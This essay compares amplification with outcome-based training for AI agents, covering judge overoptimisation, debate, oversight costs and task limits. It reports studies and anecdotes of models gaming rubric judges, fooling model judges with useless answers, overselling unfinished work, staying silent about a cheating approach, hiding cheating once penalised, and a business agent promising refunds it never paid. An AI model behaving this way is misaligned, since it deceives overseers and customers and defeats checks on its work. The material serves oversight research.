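Suppose an agent trained on approval satisfies its customers on 80 of 100 jobs, but 20 of those 80 have a flaw that appears after a year. An imitator satisfies them on 70 jobs, five of which have such a flaw. The first agent looks better on delivery, but after a year only 60 of its jobs are still satisfactory, compared with 65 of the imitator's. A developer who compared the two after three months would choose the wrong method, and might then train several more rounds of helpers on flawed work.

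An agent that learns to please the judge is awkward for amplification because the method's best chance against outcome-based training is on tasks such as transit planning, where results come late and mistakes are therefore discovered late. A rival trained on early results would similarly miss mistakes that appear later, so the delay doesn't necessarily favour either method, but it makes any early comparison between them unreliable.

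### What happened with human ratings

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how a model's quality changes as it is trained harder on an imperfect judge. They used a large reward model in place of the human and trained smaller reward models to predict its ratings. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the language model simply picked the best of many answers, the true score roughly followed

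R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects the errors in the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but the score still fell after it.

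That experiment used a model in place of the human. In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested people, who had between three and ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long texts or programs written to solve a problem. After standard training on human feedback, people approved the model's output more often, but it wasn't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

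The judges had tight time limits and no help from a model, so an amplified judge might have done better. Developers have since handed much of the rating to models, which can read a long text in seconds, but agents have learned to game these judges too.

### Model judges and rubrics

Many of the recent experiments use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a task. For example, a medical answer might have to mention a particular side effect. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The amplified human does something similar when she splits "How good is this?" into smaller questions, except that somebody fixes the rubric before the agent acts.

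Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in a judge to test whether a small language model would learn to exploit them. In each case, the judge gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise in the answer. Across four such features and two kinds of task, the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight cases. On a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the clean judge raised this to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The other two models that gamed the medical judge scored slightly above the untrained model, but lost most of the benefit of training.

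The gaming began anywhere between training step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already occurred in good answers, since training then reinforced them together. A developer who tested a judge for only 200 steps would have missed some of the problems.

Real judges have weaknesses that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models from different companies check the results. They measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on the medical questions during training, while with the strong one it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weak judge often accepted an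 answer that met only half of a criterion, or inferred a claim the answer never made. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8 percent of medical questions when they used the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and very little was for errors it should avoid.

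This second result is more worrying for amplification. The strong judge answered most of the small questions correctly, but the agent still got worse because too few of those questions were about falsehoods. Leike and colleagues had warned of this when they required the user to have every aspect of a result assessed. An amplified human isn't limited to a fixed rubric and can add a question when she sees a new kind of bad answer, but she first has to notice that the answer is bad.

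#### Judges that fail together

Researchers usually detect gaming by comparing the training judge with a better one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for the point where scores from a stronger judge, from another model family, start falling while the training judge's scores keep rising. A fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

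But an agent may learn to fool both judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to copy a larger judge's ratings, then trained language models on the small judges' ratings. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the larger judge's scores followed the usual pattern and eventually fell. Using bigger judges of this kind only delayed the fall. When the small judges had learned from the larger judge to reason at length, the larger judge's scores kept rising, so by that measure the training had worked.

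The researchers then read the output and found that one of the models, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had learned to write answers that didn't do the task but got high ratings from model judges. The trick also worked on a different model that served as the judge on a public benchmark. The trained model beat the baseline there on about 90 percent of creative writing tasks, a better score than some far stronger systems had. The researchers changed the larger judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

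This is close to the case Hubinger worried about, in which approval makes a system look competitive when it isn't. Anyone who read a few of the answers could see that they were useless, but a similar deception in a long technical report would take much more reading to find.

Several fixes keep the same judge but change the criteria it uses. Rubric Dropout hides some of the criteria at random at every step, so that the agent never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, but it can't cover every fault the agent will find later. Mahmoud and colleagues instead propose a signal for when to stop training. They compare how likely the model is to give rubric-guided answers with and without seeing the rubric, and stop when the gap no longer shrinks. In their runs, this happened within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers'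 scores peaked. Stopping prevents further damage, but it doesn't improve the agent beyond what training with that judge can achieve.

### Work that is hard to check

Those experiments used small models and short answers. In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, described similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long jobs. The account is based on one researcher's everyday use rather than a controlled experiment. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. He suspected that training had rewarded work that looked good to a grader.

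In one case, several agents worked in parallel on raising a score, and he asked another agent to merge their approaches. One approach had scored much better by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't mention this, and he wasted time having it tune the combination. When he asked about cheating, it told him immediately.

He also had separate copies of the model review the work. These reviewers helped, but the agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them that an unfinished job was done. Their ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. An amplified judge who relied on such reviewers would reward the wrong runs.

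The researcher pushed the models unusually hard, and he expected less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He saw about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

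Human judges face a further difficulty because models have become very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text conversations with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

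Policy questions have no agreed answers, so the experiments don't show that people came to believe anything false. The systems may have persuaded them with good arguments. But a judge who changes her mind after reading an agent's argument can't easily tell whether it was good or only persuasive.

### Letting a second model argue back

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Proponents hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. An agent that exaggerated how well a repair worked would then face an opponent with an incentive to point that out.

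Early tests in 2024 were encouraging where the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Khan and colleagues had models argue about a story that only the debaters could read, using quotations that a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Model judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But Khan and colleagues made the debaters persuasive mainly by choosing among several candidate arguments, and did not train them intensively to exploit the judge.

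Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in the same year, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics, the results were mixed. Arnesen and colleagues did train models to win debates, and the judges became more accurate. Training a lone consultant to persuade did not improve accuracy. This suggests that the opponent helps, at least when the dispute is about a text that the debaters can quote.

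Arguments too long to check are harder to deal with. A dishonest debater can divide a claim into a hundred plausible steps, one of which contains an error that neither debater can find. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is false but can't show why. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem. A prover model breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives each a probability. The prover may then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

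The estimator doesn't have to locate the error. If it assigns a 99 percent probability to each step being correct, as in the earlier chain of 100 steps, it assigns only about 37 percent to the whole argument. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent needs, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't alter the conclusion.

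That condition limits the result. An estimator that is 99 percent sure of each step will doubt even a correct proof if it needs a hundred steps, so the method favours arguments with several independent lines of support. The result is also a proof about ideal players and doesn't show how trained models would behave. In a later trial, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one. Such claims have published evidence on both sides for the debaters to quote, but an opponent disputing an agent's forecast for a transit system may have little.

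### Telling the judge what the agent knows

Christiano's preferred overseer, who knows everything the agent knows, would also be harder to fool. He called this informed oversight. A judge can be more intelligent than the agent without knowing everything it knows. Suppose an agent has to write an original story and copies an obscure one. A judge who is a much better critic than the agent may still praise it, because she would have to search every published story to find the source, while the agent only has to remember where it got the text.

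An imitator needs this remedy less, because it is trained to give the human's own answer, which draws only on what she knows. An agent trained on ratings can learn things that its judge never learns, and the ratings don't reward it for sharing them.

The easiest way to find flaws in an agent's work is to ask the agent. Redwood Research found that this worked surprisingly often. Models that had built a badly flawed dataset presented it without comment, then named the flaw as soon as they were asked whether there were any issues. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries, but the models seemed to recognise some flaws that they left out of their criticisms.

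The Redwood researcher built checklists and reviews around such questions. Where the problems were worst, his tailored measures resolved about 80 percent of one problem and about 50 percent of a related one. They also made the work slower and more bloated, and he doubted a general-purpose version would do as well. He found that reviewers became less reliable when agents were already using similar reviews to decide what to work on.

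The main weakness of asking the agent about its flaws is that it answers honestly only because nothing has yet taught it otherwise. If the judge lowers the rating whenever the agent admits a flaw, training will favour agents that don't admit any. OpenAI's model similarly stopped mentioning its cheating once the company penalised it for saying so. A developer could reward admissions instead, but would then need a way to tell real flaws from invented ones.

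Knowledge from other sources also gives some protection. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and learning more about a policy is much easier than learning everything a trained agent knows.

### Restricting what the judge sees

A more drastic remedy is to show the judge too little to mislead her. Researchers distinguish a high-bandwidth overseer, who can read a substantial text at once, from a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only a very short message. Saunders explained that low bandwidth is meant to protect the whole tree. Some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn a human against the task. She could then pass it on to her colleagues, so a single such input could corrupt many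 of them. If the messages are short enough, the developer can check every possible one in advance.

The messages have to be very short. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word messages, and one person would need about eight working years to check them all at a minute each. Three-word messages would take more than 8,000 working years. A low-bandwidth overseer who translates a document could therefore never read a sentence. She would have to look at a word or two, apply a rule and pass on the result.

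Wei Dai objected that it isn't clear how such people could carry out complex tasks unless the team as a whole ran arbitrary computer programs. The proof for EXP works this way, and somebody still has to supply the program. If the program came from a search for whatever scores well, the humans would only be running it, and their good sense would no longer make the answer trustworthy.

Hubinger would instruct the humans not to run arbitrary programs, and accepted that this could make the system less competitive. He thought a high-bandwidth overseer was generally necessary and doubted that a low-bandwidth one could do very much. Dai replied that a safety claim means little unless it specifies a level of capability, since a team that answers only simple arithmetic questions is trivially safe. Hubinger agreed and said he expected a tree of real people with careful instructions was more likely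 to be uncompetitive than unsafe. Nobody has shown a low-bandwidth team doing competitive work on a hard task, so for now its defenders have the burden of proof.

A milder limit might still be useful. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI systems that had to write messages of about 50 words at human speed, instead of almost 300 words at once. Under these limits, the systems were no more persuasive than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. The study was about political persuasion, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. It also found that the systems' advantage came from supplying more information quickly, which is what a judge needs from her helpers. Even the restricted systems still moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limits.

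Saunders suggested other partial restrictions, such as limiting debaters to direct quotations from a human text or to phrases that people had written in advance. A sceptical judge could also reject anything she didn't quickly understand, helped by a model trained to reject whatever was unlike her past cases. Like any strict judge, she would then also reject good ideas she couldn't follow.

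## What does it cost to train and run?

A judge who asks helpers about every action may be harder to fool than one who answers immediately, but she is slower and more expensive. Amplification requires a developer to provide human time and, during training, computation for the amplified judge. The finished system also needs computation and causes delay each time somebody uses it. Outcome-based training needs a lot of computation too, so the comparison depends on how much amplification adds. The prices and times in the worked examples are invented.

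### One level of help instead of a whole tree

Take a judge who splits each question into five sub-questions. Her helpers split each of those into five more, and so on for four levels below her. With one model call per question, a single rating takes

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

calls, and rating 100,000 actions takes 78.1 million. A distilled model has already learned to answer a sub-question without a tree of its own. If a model also plays the judge, each rating then takes one call for her and five for the replies. The 100,000 ratings take 600,000 calls, and at one cent per call the bill falls from $781,000 to $6,000.

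The developer has to train the helpers first. If every model copied the amplified human perfectly, four rounds of training would produce a helper equivalent to a team of 156 people. Five such helpers and the judge would be equivalent to 781 people. With 100,000 examples in each round, the four rounds and the final ratings would take at most 3 million calls, about 1/26 as many as the full trees. Real models lose some accuracy at each level, so a developer would need more examples or extra checks.

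Distillation therefore moves most of the compute into training. The finished model gives in one call roughly what the tree gave in 781, so it takes about 3,850 uses to save as many calls as the 3 million used in training. A product that handles millions of requests passes that point quickly, while a developer who needs only a hundred answers would do better to run the trees.

In the 2018 puzzles, producing an answer took between three and ten calls to each of two models. Christiano and colleagues then trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. They also had the model read each puzzle only once for all the questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. Helpers who answer five questions about the same payment program could share one reading of it too. But a developer can't reuse ratings as freely as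 answers, because the agent soon stops proposing the actions that the judge rated.

An automatic test is still far cheaper than a judge. If a job consists of 50 actions, 100,000 actions make up 2,000 jobs. The agent's own calls cost $1,000. Testing each finished job at one cent per test adds $20, whereas rating every action adds $6,000. When no program can measure the result, the judge becomes the cheaper option. If an expert had to inspect each finished job for an hour at $60, outcome-based training would cost $120,000 in inspections alone.

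### Replacing the human on most questions

Rating the 100,000 actions at ten minutes each would take a person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. Rating only 1 percent of them would take about 167 hours. At $60 an hour, that would reduce the cost from $1 million to $10,000.

A model has to make the other 99,000 judgements. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate the human, but Hubinger points out that the main model can do this itself. It can replace her on a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident. He considers this effectively the same as having a person answer every time.

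This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors, because a confident mistake never reaches a person. The developer can set aside some human time for random checks. Suppose people judge the 500 actions about which the model is least sure and 500 chosen at random, and the model confidently misjudges 200 of the 100,000 actions in the same way. The random checks then miss all 200 with probability

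0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Spending all 1,000 human judgements on random checks would reduce this to about 14 percent, but would leave none for the questions the model finds hard. The odds also change during training. If the agent learns that the wrongly rated actions get high ratings, it will propose them more often, which makes the error more harmful and easier to catch.

People notice things that automatic grading misses. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several copies of Claude search for information together. Human testers saw that early versions kept choosing pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. The developers then added advice about source quality to the agents' instructions.

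Christiano and colleagues expected real tasks to need many more human decisions than their puzzles, partly because imitating the human might require a high-quality language model. Such models now exist, and the lead agent in Anthropic's system already follows written instructions to divide questions and brief its helpers. Human time is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, though people still have to check whether the model divides questions well.

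### How much each example teaches

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The comparison of training signals below assumes a job of 50 actions with 300 tokens each.

| Training signal | Most it can convey per job | What the developer pays for |
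|---|---|---|
| Imitation: the amplified human writes every action | 15,000 tokens × 16 bits = 240,000 bits | A complete answer, which training can reuse |
| Approval: she rates every action on a 20-point scale | 50 ratings × 4.3 bits ≈ 216 bits | New ratings whenever the agent's behaviour changes |
| Measured result: the job passes or fails | 1 bit | One test, which may be almost free or very expensive |

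These limits exaggerate the advantage of imitation. Many tokens are predictable from the ones before, and much of the remaining information concerns wording. One bit that reveals whether a repair works can be more useful than a thousand bits about how the engineer phrased her report. The test also often conveys less than its maximum. If only one attempt in ten passes, a result carries about 0.47 bits on average.

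*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that moving from predicting text to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn from in each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The estimate counts bits of information without measuring how useful they are, so a method that supplies a thousand times more bits won't necessarily train a model a thousand times faster.

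Hubinger thought imitation could be cheap enough to compete if its signal was rich enough for a model to learn from few examples. One of his reasons was that imitative amplification is a language-modelling problem, so general progress in language modelling should carry over to it. This has become more plausible since 2020 because developers can start from far better models. But rivals can start from the same models, so this progress helps amplification keep up without giving it a lead. It also doesn't replace what rivals gain afterwards by training on results.

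He also answered the objection that imitation treats every example alike and so wastes effort on unimportant ones. A developer can use active learning, which selects the examples that would teach the model most. If 5 percent of questions are difficult, a random sample of 1,000 for humans to answer will include about 50 difficult ones, while a perfect selection could consist entirely of difficult ones. The developer can also give important examples more weight, and a perfect imitator would still get the best possible score. Both methods require knowing which examples are important. A model's uncertainty is an indicator that is easy to compute, but it again misses mistakes the model makes confidently.

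### What a model judge costs in training

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* measures the cost of a training method between imitation and approval. A student model writes an answer, a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, and training makes the student's choices more like the teacher's. The student gets detailed feedback, as in imitation, but on its own attempts, as in approval. It can therefore practise recovering from its own mistakes, which a student that only copies finished answers never does.

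The company, which provides tools for training models, based its work on results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models. The developers started with a small model that solved 55.0 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while feedback from a teacher model raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. This tenfold saving is large but far smaller than a count of bits would suggest.

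In Thinking Machines' run, the teacher would have needed about as much computation as the student, even though the calculation assumed a teacher four times as large. A teacher that only calculates probabilities can read the whole answer in one pass, whereas the student has to write it token by token. An amplified judge also has to write sub-questions and read the replies, so judging would take more computation.

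Training on a teacher's feedback is no longer unusual. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers to train its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer who adopted amplification would therefore already have many of the tools needed for distillation.

The remaining difficulty is finding a good teacher. Qwen's teacher was already better than its student, and the 1,800 hours don't include training that teacher. Amplification has to build its teacher from the student, perhaps by showing one copy of the model the helpers' replies and having it grade the answers of a copy that hasn't seen them. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement in mathematics, with verified solutions in place of the helpers' replies, and reported that it needed between an eighth and a quarter of the tokens that reinforcement learning did. Helpers'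 replies may be wrong, so amplification would probably save less.

Thinking Machines also trained myopically, giving each token credit only for its own grade. Taking later tokens into account made no practical difference. This fits the MONA results, though the teacher in this case could already solve the problems.

Anthropic tried using several model judges for its research system, each assessing one part of the output, but found that a single call agreed best with people. The single judge was especially effective when the question had a clear answer. A developer should therefore check that the five extra calls improve the ratings before paying for them 100,000 times.

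### Paying for help in use

Systems of cooperating agents give an idea of what Amp(M) would cost in daily use and how much better its answers might be, although their developers generally didn't train them by amplification.

Anthropic's multi-agent research system did 90.2 percent better on the company's own test than a single agent using Claude Opus 4, the system's lead model. It also took more tokens to run. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or roughly 3.75 times as many as a single agent.

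The benefit may come mostly from the extra tokens. On a public test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in Anthropic's results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and teams with the same number of reasoning tokens, on questions that required several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39.0 percent correctly on average, while a team that divided the question into parallel parts answered 34.2 percent. Single agents matched or beat the best teams at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

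Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that helpers write from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. The theorem assumes that the agent uses all of C, and real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. Teams can then catch up or come out ahead, because each helper has less to read.

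This suggests a cheaper form of amplification, in which the developer lets one copy of the model think for longer and trains the model on the result. The model might learn as much per token as it would from a team of copies, but humans would lose the separate sub-questions that let them see how the system reached its answer.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The changes in success rate below are relative to a single agent.

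| Team | Tokens, relative to one agent | Financial analysis | Software repair | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers work alone and a program joins their results | 1.6× | +57% | −15% | −70% |
| A lead agent directs the helpers | 3.9× | +81% | −3% | −50% |
| Helpers discuss the task as equals | 3.6× | +75% | −5% | −42% |
| A lead agent directs helpers who also talk to each other | 6.2× | +73% | −2% | −39% |

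The team with a lead agent most resembles amplification. It did well in finance because separate helpers could study regulation, company filings and operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the stone and craft a wall in three steps. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which all the agents could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

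Across all six kinds of task, the average change was −0.3 percent. Amplification can work with an inefficient team but not with one that does worse than a single model, so training on the Minecraft team's output would make the model worse. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. If that holds generally, a developer would have to keep switching to harder tasks as the model improved. The threshold is rough, because their statistical model explained less than half of the variation and the software tests used only 20 problems per combination.

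Adding helpers doesn't reduce the cost indefinitely either. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens as the team grew, so the team's total rose too.

Rivals trained on results also use computation to reason when they answer questions. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's data that matching the gain from 100 times more computation in use typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, training a rival to need less reasoning would be expensive, which makes the cost of helpers look less extravagant by comparison. Epoch AI argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls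 fast. Falling prices would help both sides. If the price of a given capability halved every six months, a system that cost six times as much to run as its rival would take a little over 15 months to reach the rival's current price. Hubinger thought a constant-factor overhead would probably be acceptable even in a race.

### When the answer comes too late

A delay in rating the agent's actions during training rarely rules out a task. The judge can rate recorded actions days later, as long as she sees only what the agent knew at the time, and the agent doesn't have to wait for her. Once trained, the agent responds as fast as any other model of its size, so a developer could use slow, careful ratings to train it for quick decisions.

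Delay matters when the helpers have to take part in each decision. If dividing a question, answering a sub-question and combining the answers take three seconds each, one level of help takes nine seconds and four levels take 27, as long as all the helpers at a level work at once. If each question has five sub-questions and each depends on the answer to the one before, four levels take about 47 minutes. A person who spends ten minutes on each action would need more than eight hours for a 50-action job.

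Even a nine-second delay is too long for live help in spoken conversation, high-speed trading, fast physical control, or stopping an attack that spreads through a network within seconds. If a person approves every step, the method is also too slow for an urgent software repair. For these tasks, the developer has to rely on the distilled model alone.

Research and planning tasks allow much more time to answer. Anthropic cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90 percent by running three to five helpers at once and letting each use several tools in parallel. The lead agent still had to wait for the slowest helper before it could continue, but that delay matters little to a city planning a transit system that will take years to build.

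## Is the method confined to narrow contexts?

A trained agent can act quickly even if its judge was slow, so speed alone doesn't restrict amplification to research and planning. The method might still work only on tasks that people can put into words, only on tasks whose actions an amplified human can rate, only on short tasks, or only in situations like those in training.

These limits have different causes. The need for a competent judge comes from the method itself and is the hardest to remove. The restriction to words comes partly from the method and partly from developers' habit of training on text. Nothing in the method restricts it to short tasks, although today's agents are worse at long ones. Unfamiliar situations are difficult for every system that learns from examples, including amplification's rivals.

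### What people can put into words

Hubinger expected imitation of language to be enough for highly cognitive work, and he counted images and videos embedded in text as language. That covers most office work, which consists of looking at a screen, typing and clicking. A model can do all of this by reading a picture of the screen and writing the next command. He also thought the first advanced AI systems probably wouldn't need fine motor control, because their most important job would be to help design their successors.

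Results on computer use support him. OSWorld, published in 2024, tests agents on 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as changing a spreadsheet or editing a picture. When it came out, the best model completed 12 percent of the tasks and people completed 72 percent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. Most of the tasks take a person only minutes, so the score is weak evidence that an agent could handle a week of office work. The scores do show that pictures and text carry enough information for the tasks, but developers have trained such agents largely on task outcomes, so the scores don't show that an amplified human's ratings would have trained them equally well.

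She should at least be able to give ratings here. A click on "Send" is easy to describe, and she can ask a helper, "Who would receive this message?" Software work is easier still because the program, the error messages and the agent's commands are already text.

### Robot control

Hubinger's doubt about fine motor control has proved less justified if it means that language models can't move robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 model wrote robot movements as strings of numbers, much as it wrote words. Developers have since tended to divide the work. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025, one model plans the task and writes an instruction for each step, and another turns the instruction and the camera images into movement. Figure, a robot company, described its three-layer Helix 02 system in January 2026. The slowest layer interprets language and the scene,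 a faster one sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and the fastest keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained the fastest layer on recordings of human motion and on practice in simulation.

Amplification has little to add to the faster layers of control. A person can steer a robot's arm through a task, and a model can learn to imitate her. But copies of the model can't help her steer better, because she has no time to ask them a question and probably couldn't phrase a useful one. A controller that issues 50 commands a second issues 180,000 in an hour, and nobody can say whether any one of them was good. She could rate the finished task instead, such as a folded shirt, but she would then be judging the result rather than the individual commands.

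Robots do seem to benefit from learning from the results of their actions. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that starts from human demonstrations, then learns from people's corrections and from its own successes and failures. The company reported that the last stage more than doubled the amount of work the robot got done on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. Christiano wrote that he was fine with amplification failing at tasks that a reinforcement learner couldn't solve either. But reinforcement learners can solve motor control tasks, so the method has a real gap there.

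The planning layer is more promising for amplification, though current models do not always plan well. In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner around an office to deliver butter. Software handled the driving, and the models only decided where to go and what to do there. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent. Newer models may well do better. An amplified human could rate decisions like these, because she can tell whether the robot should look for butter in the kitchen.

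### Actions that somebody can rate

Strategic advice is hard to rate, even though it is easy to put into words. Suppose a company asks whether to enter a foreign market. The judge can have her helpers check the sales figures, research the competitors and read the local law. She may still have no good way to choose between two sensible plans, and even five years later nobody will know how the rejected one would have turned out.

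*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such tasks as yes-or-no questions that have a true answer, but one that people can't access and have only rough indicators of. Examples include whether a statement is true and whether an agent harmed anybody during a long job. Developers can pay people to answer for now, but the speaker expected that to stop working eventually.

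An agent trained on a judge's ratings has no other source of guidance, so the method limits it to the kinds of action she can rate. Better helpers let her rate more kinds, but she may improve unevenly. Wei Dai worried that amplification could become good at some tasks much sooner than at others. For example, designing a more destructive weapon might be easier to divide into parts than finding a lasting peace. Similarly, an agent in a company could do most of the daily work well and still give poor advice on the few decisions that determine whether the company survives.

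### Jobs that last for months

Myopic training doesn't limit an agent to short tasks, because the judge can look ahead when she rates an action. In Christiano's account, an approval-directed agent serves what its overseer wants now, which may be a plan for the next ten years. A laboratory agent that orders a chemical in January for an experiment in June can get a high rating in January if the judge knows about the experiment.

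Recent agents have worked on long projects, but mostly ones where they had a number to improve. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory over several rounds, while people prepared and loaded the materials. The experiments tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins and cut the cost of production by 40 percent. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 developed and tested their own research ideas and shared their findings in a forum, also to raise a single score. A laboratory director also has to decide, without any such measure, which questions deserve six months of work.

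A bank balance can be a misleading measure of how well a business is run. Andon Labs also runs a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in early 2026, a record at the time, but it also promised customers refunds that it never paid. An amplified judge reading the messages could have rated those promises poorly on the day the model made them. An agent trained on her ratings would probably have earned less but managed the business better for anyone who wanted it to keep its customers.

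### Situations unlike those in training

A distilled model learns from a sample of questions and then has to answer others. Neither amplification nor training on results solves this problem. For example, a payment program can develop a fault that no agent has seen before, whichever method the developer used to train the agent.

One remedy is to make the agent stop. For a separate proposal, in which an agent learns a single kind of task from human feedback, Hubinger suggests training it to halt whenever its situation looks too unlike its training. This makes the agent safer and also narrower, especially on long jobs. If a business agent has a 5 percent chance each week of meeting something that makes it halt, the chance that it gets through half a year without stopping is

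0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Amplification is better than stopping entirely, because the agent can pass an unfamiliar decision to a person with helpers and then continue. Most businesses could accept the delay and expense once a month, but the delay would be unworkable for a robot in the middle of a movement. The method also works only if the agent recognises that the situation is unfamiliar.

### Adding a reward for results

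A developer can widen the method by adding a reward for task performance. Hubinger describes a version in which the model still learns to imitate the amplified human, but also earns a reward when its answers help her do well at a task, such as managing a simulated shop. The reward can teach long-term strategies that imitation alone might not, and imitation gives the model something to learn from while success is still rare.

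One common way to combine the two uses the amplified human as an anchor. Let p(a) be how often she would recommend action a, q(a) how often the model does, and R(a) the measured result. Training then maximises

E_q[R(a)] − β D(q, p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q has moved away from p, and β sets how heavily training penalises the move. The best solution is

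q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

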